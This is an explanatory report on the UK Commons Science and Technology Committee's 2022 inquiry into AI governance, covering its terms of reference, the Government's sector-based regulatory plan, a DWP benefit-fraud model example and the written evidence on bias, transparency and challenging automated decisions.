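# The House of Commons inquiry into the governance of artificial intelligence: its launch, terms of reference and written evidence, 2022

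## Why did MPs open an inquiry into AI governance in October 2022?

On 20 October 2022 the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, a cross-party group of MPs, opened an inquiry into the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) in the United Kingdom. Governance here includes the laws, regulators and official guidance that affect how companies and public bodies use AI. The Committee asked the public six main questions and set a deadline of 25 November 2022 for answers. The inquiry ran until 28 May 2024, according to UK Parliament's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*. The Committee, later renamed the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, had published more than 100 written submissions by August 2023, according to its interim report, *The governance of artificial intelligence* (2023).

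The Committee wrote in its launch notice that organisations were using AI to find patterns in large datasets, make predictions and automate processes, and that AI's role in the economy and society was growing. MPs would look at biased algorithms in the public and private sectors, the lack of transparency about how organisations apply AI, and how people can challenge automated decisions. The lawyer Tom Whittaker, in *MPs to examine regulating AI in new inquiry*, reproduced the notice and a statement by the Committee's chair, the Conservative MP Greg Clark. Clark said that AI had extraordinary potential, but that there were concerns about how well the existing regulatory system suited it. He said effective regulation was crucial "with machines making more and more decisions that impact people's lives", and that the Committee looked forward to examining the Government's proposals in detail.

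UKAuthority, a news site on public-sector technology, pointed out that the Committee released its statement hours before Liz Truss resigned as leader of the Conservative Party. She left office as prime minister within the week. Her resignation made it unclear who would be responsible for those proposals, which ministers had published in July under her predecessor, Boris Johnson.

### How a select committee inquiry works

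Select committees are Parliament's main means of questioning the government in detail between elections. According to UK Parliament's *Select Committees*, those that shadow a department have up to 11 members and examine its spending, policies and administration. Only backbenchers may sit on them, not ministers, whips or anyone else on the government payroll. In the summer of 2023 this committee had six Conservative members, four Labour and one from the Scottish National Party.

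Inquiries have no formal template but usually follow the same course. The committee publishes terms of reference, the questions that set the inquiry's scope, and invites anyone to submit written evidence. Academics, think tanks, companies, lobby groups and private individuals reply. The committee then calls some of them, along with officials and ministers, to give oral evidence at public hearings. Finally, it agrees a report with recommendations. The government has undertaken to reply to every report within about two months, though it often takes longer, as the Institute for Government's *Select committees* notes.

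A select committee has limited formal powers. It can "send for persons, papers and records", but it cannot use that power to compel ministers, other MPs or members of the House of Lords to attend. It can summon private witnesses, but parliamentary practitioners generally accept that committees have no means of enforcing this, so they rely on goodwill and the embarrassment that a refusal would cause. Committees also cannot make law, and ministers are free to reject their recommendations. They can still put real pressure on ministers. The Institute for Government notes that Amber Rudd had to resign as home secretary in 2018 after inadvertently misleading a select committee. Michelle Donelan, the minister responsible for AI, appeared before the AI inquiry on 13 December 2023, according to the list of hearings on UK Parliament's inquiry page, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*.

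Most Commons select committees follow one department, but the Science and Technology Committee scrutinised science policy across all of them. It also had specific responsibility for the Government Office for Science, which supports the government's chief scientific adviser, as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Role* explains. Another part of its job was to ensure that policy rested on sound scientific evidence. AI regulation belonged at the time to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, which had its own select committee. The science committee came to the subject through its cross-departmental remit, which made it well placed to ask about uses of AI that no single department controlled.

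Clark knew the policy from his time in government. He was science minister in 2014 and 2015 and business secretary from July 2016 to July 2019, according to Research Professional News' *Commons science committee chair Greg Clark departing as MP* (2024). He was therefore business secretary in April 2018, when the Government agreed a deal worth nearly £1 billion with the AI industry. He first chaired the Committee from January 2020 until July 2022, when he joined Johnson's last cabinet as secretary of state for levelling up, housing and communities. He was therefore a member of the cabinet that published the July plan. He returned to the back benches after Truss took office, and on 11 October he became chair again as the only nominee, as Times Higher Education reported. The Committee opened the AI inquiry nine days later.

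### The plan before the Committee

The policy that MPs proposed to examine dated back to at least 2018, when the Government agreed with a House of Lords committee that a general law on AI would be inappropriate at that stage and that sector regulators were best placed to judge what their sectors needed. The Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport returned to the question in September 2021 with its *National AI Strategy* (2021), a ten-year plan that aimed to give Britain the world's "most trusted and pro-innovation system for AI governance".

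The strategy defended the 2018 position but also listed its weaknesses. The Department argued that most harms from AI extend problems that exist without it, that a general law could settle little because the details depend on each use, and that existing regulators could respond faster than Parliament could agree on a new regime. It also acknowledged that regulators might make contradictory demands on the same company, and that their responsibilities might overlap or leave gaps. Data protection law might come to dominate AI regulation, although many AI systems use no personal data, and standards agreed abroad might overtake any national approach. The Department left three options open: to remove regulatory burdens, to keep the sector-based approach, or to add principles or rules across sectors. It promised to choose in a white paper, a formal statement of government proposals, in early 2022.

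No white paper came. On 18 July 2022 the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport published *Establishing a pro-innovation approach to regulating AI* (2022), which it described as its "emerging thinking". In effect it combined the second option with a non-binding form of the third. Existing regulators would govern AI according to its use in their own fields, an arrangement the Department called context-based, and six shared principles would hold their work together:

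1. Ensure that AI is used safely. Every regulator would assess the risk to safety in its own sector, including sectors where safety had not been a main concern.
2. Ensure that AI is technically secure and works as designed. Developers would test their systems and train them on relevant, representative data.
3. Make AI appropriately transparent and explainable. Where the stakes were high, regulators might prohibit decisions that nobody could explain, for example in a tribunal.
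4. Build considerations of fairness into AI. Each regulator would define fairness for its own sector and decide where it mattered.
5. Define who is responsible. A person or company, never the system, would answer for the results.
6. Clarify routes to redress or contestability, meaning the ability of an affected person to challenge an outcome.

The principles would have no statutory force at first. The Department asked regulators to try guidance and voluntary measures before anything stricter, and to concentrate on real and identifiable risks over hypothetical ones. It also said it did not intend to create "an extensive new framework of rights for individuals". The plan itself, including its sixth principle, would therefore give no new right of challenge to a person refused a loan or a job by an automated system. Their remedy would depend on what the relevant regulator chose to require and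 the powers it already had.

Much of the argument was about the AI Act, a regulation the European Commission had proposed in April 2021 to apply one set of rules across the single market. The Department conceded that this approach could help to harmonise rules between countries, but objected that the Act's relatively fixed definition of AI lacked detail and could hinder innovation. It preferred to name two characteristics, adaptiveness (a system learns from data, so its logic can be hard to explain) and autonomy (it can act without a human's continuing control), and let regulators write the detailed definitions. It also rejected any single framework with a central list of risks, arguing that such a list would date quickly and that applications that look alike can carry very different risks in different settings. The Department acknowledged that its own approach would be less uniform.

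How serious that drawback might be depends on how well the regulators work together, and the Department's own account gave the Committee several problems to examine. No UK law had been written for AI, which was covered instead by a "patchwork" of requirements made for other purposes. Whether a law applied to a particular system was often a matter of interpretation, which was hardest on small firms without lawyers. Several regulators could oversee one use of AI for the same reason and issue conflicting instructions. Their powers also differed. The Information Commissioner's Office could fine an organisation for breaking data protection law, while the Equality and Human Rights Commission could not fine anyone for breaking equality law. An organisation using a biased hiring tool might therefore be fined or not, depending on which law applied. The Department also said that some risks were inadequately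 covered, including those related to explainability, the safety of systems and the division of responsibility among those who build and use them.

The plan largely left these problems to the regulators. One of the Department's examples was a start-up with a product built on a large language model, a system that generates text after training on vast amounts of data. The company hoped to sell legal and financial advice, and perhaps medical advice later, but uncertainty about the rules held it back. The Department said the relevant regulators would tell the company what they each expected, jointly or in a coordinated way. But it accepted that some regulators lacked the powers to apply the principles, or staff with the skills to do so. It saw no need for legislation "at this stage" but could not rule it out later.

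### Why the inquiry came when it did

The Department invited comments on the plan until 26 September 2022 and said that a white paper would follow late that year. The Committee's call for evidence opened less than a month after that consultation closed, so many organisations had already done part of the work of responding. Their evidence would now go to MPs outside the government, who would publish it, rather than to the officials responsible for the plan. The Committee also said that it would examine the white paper as part of the inquiry, and starting early would have given it evidence to use by the time ministers announced their decision.

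The EU was also preparing to regulate AI. According to Burges Salmon's *MPs' inquiry into artificial intelligence governance in the UK* (2022), EU ministers were reportedly due to adopt their text of the AI Act on 6 December 2022, eleven days after the Committee's deadline. They still had to negotiate with the European Parliament, but British companies that sold into the EU could already see the outline of the rules they would have to meet, while the UK government had not yet settled on any.

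In March 2022 the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee reported on police use of facial recognition and of tools said to predict crime. It found that forces were using them without a thorough examination of whether they worked or what their consequences were, and called the situation "a new Wild West". Computer Weekly's *Parliamentary committee launches inquiry into AI governance* (2022) reports that ministers largely rejected the findings in July, on the ground that there was already "a comprehensive network of checks and balances". That same month, another part of the Government conceded that there were gaps, overlaps and inconsistencies in the regulation of AI generally. The two positions were hard to reconcile, though not strictly contradictory, since policing has its own oversight bodies, and they gave the Commons committee good reason to ask for its own evidence.

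The Committee never said which of these considerations determined when it opened the inquiry. Its stated reasons were the growing use of AI, concerns about bias and transparency, and the coming white paper. Only the white paper was tied to that autumn, when it was expected but was not published.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 July 2022 | The Government publishes its policy paper and promises a white paper later in the year |
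| 6 September 2022 | Liz Truss succeeds Boris Johnson as prime minister |
| 20 October 2022 | The Committee opens its inquiry; Truss announces her resignation |
| 25 October 2022 | Rishi Sunak becomes prime minister |
| 25 November 2022 | The Committee's deadline for written evidence passes |
| February 2023 | Sunak creates the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology |
| 27 March 2023 | The Commons votes to rename the Committee from 26 April |
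| 29 March 2023 | The Government publishes the AI white paper |

Officials were still drafting the white paper in December 2022 or soon after, as Linkomies reported in *UK AI developments*. It was about three months late by the policy paper's timetable and about a year late by the 2021 strategy's. Labour's Peter Kyle used the second figure when he complained in the Commons of businesses' frustration, in Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2024). The policy itself had changed little. Ministers still planned no new AI legislation and no new regulator, as Inside Global Tech noted in *UK Government Adopts a Pro-Innovation Approach to AI Regulation* (2023), though the six principles had become five.

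The new department took over AI policy and the Government Office for Science, which led to the Committee's change of name. The Hansard Society's *What happens to Select Committees when Government Departments change?* explains that the Commons can either create a new committee, with a fresh election for the chair, or convert an old one. The Commons chose to convert the Science and Technology Committee. Under the order in Parallel Parliament's *Delegated Legislation* (2023), everything that committee had done counted as the work of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, so Clark and his colleagues kept their seats and the AI inquiry continued without a break. The Committee now shadowed the department responsible for the policy it was investigating. However, the people who submitted written evidence by the November deadline had only the July plan to respond to, because the white paper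 had not yet been published.

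## What did the terms of reference ask?

The Committee published six main questions, three of which came with a follow-up. Whittaker reproduced the full text. Slightly shortened, the questions were:

1. How effective is the current governance of AI in the UK? What are its strengths and weaknesses, "including for research"?
2. What would make the use of AI "more transparent and explainable to the public"?
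3. In the public and private sectors, how should people review decisions involving AI? Are the options for challenging its use adequate and, if not, how could they improve?
4. How should the use of AI be regulated, and by which body or bodies?
5. Is the legal framework for the use of AI fit for purpose, "especially in making decisions"? Does the UK need more legislation or better guidance?
6. What lessons, if any, can the UK learn from other countries?

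A machine-learning model that the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) tested in 2021–22 shows what these questions meant in practice. People who apply for Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age, can ask for an advance to pay their bills before the first payment arrives. The model used past fraud cases to predict which advances were fraudulent, and caseworkers reviewed the cases it flagged, according to the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2022). DWP first ran the model on advances it was already paying, but expected to try it early in 2022–23 on requests it had not yet paid.

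Suppose the model flags a woman's request for money and a caseworker refuses it. She then applies for a loan on a lender's website, where an algorithm rejects her without any employee seeing the application. Algorithms contributed to both refusals, but in autumn 2022 the law gave her different rights in each case.

### How effective is current governance?

The first question was whether existing laws, regulators and guidance, as a whole, prevented harm without obstructing useful work. For the applicant, the question is whether anyone checked the model before DWP used it on her.

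DWP officials tested the model's accuracy before launch and planned to keep monitoring it. They also looked at how often it wrongly flagged honest claims from different groups, because a higher rate for one group could obstruct that group's access to benefits. By July 2022 DWP had made this comparison for only three groups, with inconclusive results. It later told MPs that it had started with age, gender and pregnancy, according to *The Department for Work and Pensions’ Accounts 2021–22* (2022), a report by the Commons Committee of Public Accounts.

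The Equality Act 2010 applied to both refusals. It forbids departments and lenders to discriminate on grounds such as sex, race and disability. This includes indirect discrimination, where an organisation applies a rule to everyone that puts one group at a particular disadvantage and cannot justify it. As a public body, DWP also had to consider how its policies affected these groups, under the Act's public sector equality duty. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces the Act, issued guidance on AI and the duty on 1 September 2022, in *Artificial intelligence in public services* (2022). From October it would work with about thirty local authorities to understand how they were using AI, according to SCL's *EHRC takes action to address discrimination in use of artificial intelligence* (2022), so it was still gathering this information when the Committee asked whether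 governance was effective.

The UK had general laws that happened to cover AI, rather than the system of AI governance that the question presupposed. The words "including for research" were ambiguous. They could refer to the rules for people who study and build AI, such as ethics review and access to data, or to the rules for scientists who use it as a tool. Clark's remark at the launch that AI was transforming "almost every area of research and business" suggests the second reading.

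### What would make AI transparent and explainable?

An organisation's use of AI is transparent if people can find out that it uses an AI system and what it uses it for. The system is explainable if someone can say why it produced a particular result. The applicant needs both, because she cannot ask why the system produced its result if she does not know that it was used.

The Government's main instrument for transparency was the Algorithmic Transparency Standard, a template on which public bodies describe the algorithms they use. It dated from November 2021, and public bodies began to pilot it the following January. The first two reports appeared in June, one on a tool that estimated patients' risk from Covid-19 and the other on a tool that recommended related pages on the government website, according to the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *Piloting the UK algorithmic transparency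 standard* (2022). Ten days before the inquiry opened, officials released a revision, described in the Centre's *Developing the Algorithmic Transparency Standard in the open* (2022), that added fields for a model's performance and the quality of its data. Public bodies could still choose whether to use the standard, and it did not cover companies, so neither DWP nor the lender had to publish anything under it.

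DWP had refused many freedom of information requests about its use of automation, according to Public Law Project's *DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments*. Ariane Adam, the charity's legal director, argued that nobody could tell whether a system worked reliably, lawfully or fairly without evaluating it, which required transparency. The Committee of Public Accounts, which examines government spending, published a letter from Adam about the algorithm three days before the AI inquiry opened.

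DWP told the Committee of Public Accounts that it faced a "challenging balance", because details of what the model looked for could help fraudsters. On 9 November, while the AI inquiry was still taking evidence, the committee found that DWP's secrecy risked eroding public trust, and asked it to report to Parliament every year on how its data analytics affected protected groups and vulnerable claimants. DWP had some reason to withhold the exact signs of fraud that a model detects, but much less reason to withhold the results of bias tests, which it had not published either. The AI inquiry assumed that more openness was desirable and asked only how to achieve it, without raising the conflict with fraud prevention.

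According to the UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*, ministers announced in February 2024 that central departments would have to use the standard. The Department for Work and Pensions published its entry, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, on 16 December 2025, but withheld most of the technical detail, including the model's architecture and a description of the data used to develop it.

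### How should people review and challenge decisions?

The applicant had the clearest right of challenge against the lender. Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the data protection law that Britain kept after Brexit, gave people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it had a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, gave the automatic refusal of online credit as an example of such a decision in *Automated decision-making and profiling* (2022). An organisation could make such a decision only if it was necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

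A lender could often rely on the contract exception, but it had to tell applicants that it used an automated process and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". The applicant could then ask for a review and send new evidence. The ICO expected the reviewer to be suitably qualified and have authority to change the decision, and the lender normally had a month to act.

Under the ICO's test, the benefit refusal fell outside Article 22 if a caseworker reviewed it before it took effect and had discretion to alter it. A token check would not count. DWP did not tell caseworkers why the model had flagged a case, and it mixed in random cases that the model had not flagged, so that staff would not assume that every referral was fraudulent. These precautions probably made the caseworkers' judgement more independent, but they also meant that the person who refused the advance could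 not tell the applicant why the model had flagged her case. DWP still had to handle her data fairly and give her access to it. But outside Article 22, the ICO described telling people about an algorithm's part in a decision as good practice.

She could also ask the High Court for judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a public body acted lawfully, not whether its decision was the best one. In 2020, for example, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had breached the equality duty by not doing enough to check the software for racial or sex bias. Claimants need the court's permission, normally have three months at most to start and may have to pay the other side's costs. She could not use judicial review against a private lender, but she could complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free.

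An ordinary appeal might correct a mistaken refusal, but it would be unlikely to show her whether the model treated people like her unfairly. The Department for Work and Pensions' (DWP) *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares other age groups with people aged 35 to 44. In 2024–25 the model flagged some groups more often than that one, even though its referrals from them were less likely to be correct. Nobody could have detected that pattern from a single refusal. DWP judged the risk of discrimination minimal and kept the model in use, but said it would retrain it. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* reports that, over three years, staff rejected about 7,000 requests the model had flagged.

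The Committee asked about decisions "involving" AI, a much wider category than the "solely" automated decisions covered by Article 22. Its wording covered the caseworker's refusal as well as the lender's. The Committee also asked about the public and private sectors in one question, although the routes for challenging a decision were quite different in each.

### Who should regulate AI?

If the applicant wanted a regulator to step in, she would first have to work out which one. The ICO dealt with personal data and the EHRC with discrimination, whether the decision was a lender's or DWP's. The Financial Conduct Authority supervised lenders, but DWP had no equivalent regulator for its benefit decisions. The National Audit Office examined DWP's accounts, and the Committee of Public Accounts suggested that the independent Social Security Advisory Committee might help support public trust in DWP's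 algorithms, but neither the Audit Office nor the Advisory Committee could overturn a refusal.

The ICO, the Financial Conduct Authority, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Competition and Markets Authority coordinated their work through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The Committee took evidence from all four regulators and the forum's chief executive on 25 October 2023, according to UK Parliament's list of hearings. The forum did not include the EHRC, the regulator most directly responsible for bias, which was one of the inquiry's main concerns.

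The Government's July plan kept this division of labour. CMS's *UK Government sets out proposals for a new AI Rulebook* contrasted it with the central national body planned under the EU's draft AI Act. The Committee's phrase "body or bodies" allowed for either model, but the Committee asked how the use of AI should be regulated, and so assumed that regulation was needed.

### Is the law fit for purpose?

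The applicant's case shows a gap in the law. She can demand an explanation of the logic and a human review if a machine alone refuses her, but she loses those rights if a machine singles her out and a person then refuses her, even though the algorithm may have mattered just as much. Guidance could define more precisely for DWP when a caseworker's involvement is too slight to count, but only legislation could extend Article 22's rights to decisions that an algorithm merely influenced.

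This was the practical difference between the Committee's two options, more legislation or better guidance. The question did not include a third possibility, stronger enforcement of existing law.

Ministers planned no general AI law, but on 18 July 2022, the day they published the AI policy paper, they introduced the Data Protection and Digital Information Bill, which would have replaced Article 22. That bill never became law. Parliament later replaced the article through the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. These provisions are now in force, according to the ICO's *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*. The new definition is clearer, but, as in 2022, the special safeguards do not apply to the applicant's refused advance if the caseworker's review was meaningful.

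### What could the UK learn from other countries?

The obvious comparison was with the EU. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act classed AI systems as high-risk if public authorities used them to judge entitlement to benefits or lenders used them to assess creditworthiness. Their makers would have had to meet requirements on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight before putting them on the market. This would have given the applicant more protection before either decision, but little help afterwards. Computer Weekly noted that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was urging the EU to add a "comprehensive remedies framework" for people affected by AI.

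The UK had already learned from the EU. Article 22, the applicant's strongest protection against the lender, came from the EU's data protection regulation. By writing "if any", the Committee made no commitment to learn more, but in asking the question it assumed that rules made for another legal system could be useful in Britain.

### How the Committee later described its aims

Four of the six questions, those on transparency, review, regulation and the law, refer to "the use of AI", and two of these also mention decisions. They suggest a situation in which an organisation uses a system to help it decide something about a person, who may want to know why and to object. The Committee's other statements at the launch gave the same impression. Its inquiry page listed "biased algorithms, a lack of transparency and unexplained decision-making" as concerns, according to UK Parliament. The questions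 suit a refused benefit or loan very well, but are less suited to a system that produces text or pictures for anyone who asks, where there may be no decision to explain or overturn.

In its interim report of August 2023, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee described the inquiry's purpose more broadly than the launch notice of October 2022 had. It wrote that it had launched the inquiry to examine AI's effects on the economy and society, "whether and how AI and its different uses should be regulated", and the Government's proposals. Only the last of these closely matches the launch notice. There the Committee had mentioned AI's growing role in the economy and society, but the impacts it promised to examine were those of biased algorithms.

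The change in the second aim is more significant. In 2022 the Committee asked how to regulate the use of AI. The 2023 version left open whether to regulate, and treated AI itself, as well as its uses, as something that might be regulated. The new statement omitted transparency and the right to challenge a decision, both prominent at the launch, though the report still discussed bias and systems that cannot explain their results.

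The summary sentence described the inquiry's original purpose as something closer to what the inquiry had since become, though one sentence is limited evidence. ChatGPT had appeared five days after the deadline for evidence, and the question about how AI should be regulated, and by whom, was broad enough to cover the new subject without any change to the terms of reference. The Committee still saw AI as a tool, and wrote in the same report that people instruct these systems and "use the outputs to inform, assist or augment a range of activities".

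## Who sent written evidence, and how did they answer?

The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee listed 103 entries of written evidence at the end of its interim report. About a third came from universities or from people who worked or studied at them. About fifteen companies sent evidence, including Google and DeepMind, which had the same owner, as well as Microsoft, BT, Rolls-Royce, the drug maker GSK and the driverless-car developer Wayve. The rest included trade associations, professional bodies, campaign groups such as Liberty and Big Brother Watch, the Trades Union Congress (TUC) and the performers' union Equity. Less obvious contributors included the Nutrition Society and the chair of a family charity in Nottingham.

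Two government departments sent a joint submission. The ICO also submitted evidence, as did the Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the prime minister on ethics in public office. Four health bodies sent a joint paper: the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which evaluates treatments for the NHS; the Health Research Authority; the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA); and the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and care homes.

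The list does not include OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Ofcom or the Competition and Markets Authority. When the Committee quoted OpenAI in 2023, it used the company's technical report on GPT-4, a press interview and testimony to the US Senate. By May 2024 the list had grown to 112 entries, according to the final report. Ofcom, the competition authority, the Financial Conduct Authority, the Electoral Commission, the Internet Watch Foundation and the insurer Zurich UK had submitted evidence by then, but the three AI developers still had not. Neither list includes the EHRC (the equality regulator) or DWP (the department with the fraud model), so the Committee published no written evidence from either.

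Anyone could reply, so the number of submissions on one side of a question does not show how many people agreed with that side. Some replies were also adapted from earlier material. BCS, the professional body for information technology professionals, told MPs that it had based its evidence on its response to the Government's consultation on the July plan.

### How well was governance working?

BCS (2022) answered this question with two surveys. In 2018 it asked members to rate the general standard of ethical practice in the organisations they worked for, and more than 4,400 replied. The standard was rated quite low or very low by 24%, quite high or very high by 32%, and in between by 36%. BCS concluded that standards of AI governance were not uniformly high across the UK.

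The survey supports that conclusion only indirectly. It was four years old, it covered information technology in general, and all the respondents belonged to one professional body. BCS applied it to AI on the grounds that organisations often govern AI through the same structures as their other data and digital work. This is plausible, but a firm could manage its databases carefully and still buy an untested hiring tool.

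For the other survey, in 2020, BCS commissioned YouGov to ask a representative sample of 2,076 UK adults which organisations they trusted to use algorithms to make decisions about them personally. A majority (53%) said they trusted none. Health and social care was trusted most, at 17%, compared with 11% for the police, 10% for the Government and 8% for social media companies. YouGov did not give respondents an example of a decision, so their answers could reflect distrust of algorithms, of the organisations that use them, or both.

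Whether people accept an algorithm may depend heavily on what it is for. Edwards, Gillies, Gorin and colleagues' *Submission to the Parliament's call for evidence* (2022) drew on a survey of a probability sample of 843 parents across the UK. The survey asked about public bodies linking and analysing families' records, for example to find households that might need help. Only 11% approved of this in general, but 67% found it acceptable in principle for specific ends. Trust fell when the researchers named the services involved, and it was lower among Black parents, lone parents, younger parents and those with large families. These families are also the most likely to need services, so a system is most likely to pick them out.

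Eighty-two per cent of the parents said they did not know how public bodies used their records. The researchers sent freedom of information requests to 220 local authorities about data linking and predictive analytics, but described the replies as incomplete, irrelevant and ambiguous.

*Governance of AI* (2023), from the legal charity Public Law Project, described similar difficulties with central government. The charity had found more than forty automated systems, in fields including immigration, benefits and policing, while public bodies had published only six reports under the voluntary transparency standard. One of the systems was a Home Office tool that decides which couples to investigate for a sham marriage. The Home Office had disclosed three of its eight risk factors. A graph in the tool's equality assessment indicated that it flagged 20% to 25% of couples of Bulgarian, Greek, Romanian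 and Albanian nationality, but about 10% of those involving an Indian national.

These figures could reflect bias or real differences in how often marriages are shams. An outsider could not tell which without knowing how many of the flagged couples investigators later cleared. The example is therefore better evidence of secrecy than of discrimination, though the secrecy also prevents anyone from ruling discrimination out.

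### Existing regulators or a new body?

Despite its doubts about standards, BCS supported the Government's plan to leave AI to existing regulators. It argued that a "light-touch, risk and context-based approach" was sensible because AI was still a set of emerging technologies. It wanted organisations to have as much freedom to innovate as possible, provided they could show that they were ethical, competent and accountable. Its support had one condition, which ministers had not emphasised, that regulators should be free to take a more precautionary approach to new uses that nobody had tried in real settings.

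BCS also doubted whether the MHRA was ready, because its members in health and care were unsure how effectively the regulator oversaw software. Their main example was NICE's clinical guidance, which is mostly written as prose that each software company must turn into code. NICE wanted to publish the underlying logic in a digital form that many products could use. According to BCS, the MHRA did not distinguish between that logic and the finished software containing it, so its practice did not seem to fit NICE's plan. An error in the shared logic could then spread to every product built on it.

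The large technology companies supported the Government's general direction. Google committed itself to very little when it wrote that AI was "too important not to regulate and too important not to regulate well". At a hearing, its witness favoured shared principles that supported innovation, and Microsoft's said the UK would be in a good position if it had principles that would still apply as the technology changed. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee later presented both remarks as industry support for the white paper. But the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023) is dated 22 February 2023, five weeks before ministers published the white paper, so the companies were endorsing an approach whose details they had not seen.

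The plan was weakest in the public sector, where some decisions, such as those on benefits, had no regulator to apply the principles. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor of economic law, proposed a new authority for AI in the public sector, according to a University of Bristol summary. It would govern how public bodies adopt digital technologies and ensure that they serve the public interest and comply with fundamental rights and legal standards.

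Public Law Project was less sure that a new body was necessary. It wanted an independent regulator to run a compulsory register of government algorithms, and suggested either the ICO, with more money and technical staff, or a dedicated AI regulator. The practical objection to a new authority is that it would take time to set up, which is the reason the Committee gave in 2023 when it called the sector-based approach a sensible place to start. That is a good argument for starting with existing regulators where there are some, but it does not apply to benefit decisions, which have no existing regulator.

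Others proposed better coordination between regulators. RELX, an information and analytics company, wrote that every regulator likely to issue rules on AI should have to work with the others through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. The trade body techUK suggested expanding the forum. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, saw "a lot of advantages" in the context-based approach but thought its success would depend entirely on how regulators carried it out.

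The interim report quotes neither the ICO's paper nor the joint one from the health bodies, so it includes little from regulators themselves about what they could manage. The computer scientist Nigel Shadbolt told MPs that regulators were still "trying to gear up" and to work out which technical skills they needed. In later evidence, quoted in the Committee's final report, the Financial Conduct Authority warned that autonomous systems raise questions about who is responsible for a decision, and said that more complex models would require more testing and validation.

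### New law or better guidance?

Several of the groups most critical of the Government did not think the main problem was a shortage of rights. Public Law Project held two discussions in 2022 with more than twenty participants, including people affected by automated systems. A common view was that they needed effective ways to enforce the rights they already had. The charity called existing law a patchwork of "vital, albeit imperfect, safeguards" and gave Article 22's limit on fully automated decisions as an example of one that worked. When it asked the prison and probation service about algorithms, an official replied that the service would not use them to replace human decisions with any significant impact on staff, prisoners or people on probation. The limit seems to have influenced the service before anyone went to court.

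Big Brother Watch wrote in its evidence to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that human rights, data protection and equality law all protected individuals' rights, but that it had often found systems, such as live facial recognition, that did not adequately respect those rights. Lindsey Chiswick, the Metropolitan Police's director of intelligence, told MPs in May 2023 that the force considered the necessity and proportionality of each deployment. In six deployments that year, the system had produced four correct alerts and no false ones.

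This answer on accuracy is reasonable, but it depends on how the police set the system. The National Physical Laboratory, which tested the software, found a bias against Black people when the threshold for declaring a match was low. Its scientist believed that the force was not using such low thresholds. Big Brother Watch had written in a report published the day before that the force used them in 2017 and 2018, and that its policy still seemed to let the threshold vary. A good record in one year does not guarantee that police systems will be accurate enough. Birtwistle told MPs that there was no such guarantee without a comprehensive regulatory framework.

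In some areas, better enforcement would not be enough because the law was unclear. Public Law Project cited a 2017 case in which a tax tribunal found a computer-issued penalty notice unlawful because the legislation required an individual officer to make the decision. Parliament responded in 2020 with an act that lets a computer do anything a tax officer can do. Benefits law has had a similar provision since 1998, but other departments were using automated systems without clear authority in legislation. They may have seen these systems as tools for officials, who still made the decisions.

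The main difficulty with Article 22 is also whether officials really decide, and this worried both sides. BCS supported light-touch regulation but wanted legal protection for human review. It found Article 22 hard to interpret and asked whether the article banned fully automated decisions or only gave people a right to challenge them. Public Law Project wanted the law to cover cases where an official merely approves a computer's rating, and cited figures from a Home Office tool that sorted visa applications into red, amber and green. At one centre in 2019, staff refused 45% of red-rated applications from African visitors and 0.5% of green-rated ones.

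The contrast does not prove that staff deferred to the colours. A tool that sorted applications well would also produce a large gap, and staff did approve more than half of the red ones. Edwards and colleagues suggested another way human review can fail. Parents told them that professionals believed whatever was in the file. One mother said a report described her child outside in October with no shoes on and an open coat, but left out that the child was on a trampoline. If a reviewer relies on the same faulty record as the algorithm, the review may add nothing.

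The researchers therefore wanted firmer limits than guidance could provide. They asked for explicit consent before public bodies linked or analysed a family's data, and for a ban on using such analysis to find families in need unless the authority could prove it had services to offer them. The ban would address parents' repeated complaint that families who asked for help were already being turned away. A general requirement for consent is harder to defend, because the families child protection workers most need to find may be the least likely to give it.

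Employment raised the question of who should bear any new duties. An employer might buy a hiring tool that one company had built on another's model. The TUC told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the number of parties involved made it difficult to establish who was responsible for discrimination. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted obligations on developers, providers and users alike. DeepMind also favoured sharing responsibility, but according to which part of the chain was most likely to cause harm and each party's "practical ability to comply". Under that test, a developer could argue that it had no control over what an employer did with its model, so DeepMind's position differs from the institute's more than it first appears.

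Opinions about the EU's draft AI Act did not simply split between business and campaigners. Microsoft's witness called it "a model of how not to do it", whereas BCS wanted the UK to diverge from it as little as possible so that British companies could compete in European markets. Like the Government, techUK objected to a fixed list of risks. Public Law Project was also concerned about such a list, because it would leave out systems that ought to be public. It preferred a French law of 2016, under which public agencies must list their algorithms, publish the rules they follow and tell people when they are used. Unlike Article 22, the French law covers decisions that an algorithm only supports.

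### How much explanation do people need?

Public Law Project argued that a trustworthy algorithm should be able to "show its working". Researchers and clinicians at the Birmingham AI and Digital Healthcare Group disagreed, at least for medicine. They told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that much of medicine was already "relatively black box", and that explainability was desirable but "should not be an absolute requirement" for products proven to be safe and effective. The Committee, citing the law firm Burges Salmon, added that better-performing models are likely to be harder to explain. If so, strictly requiring explainability could deprive patients of the most accurate tools.

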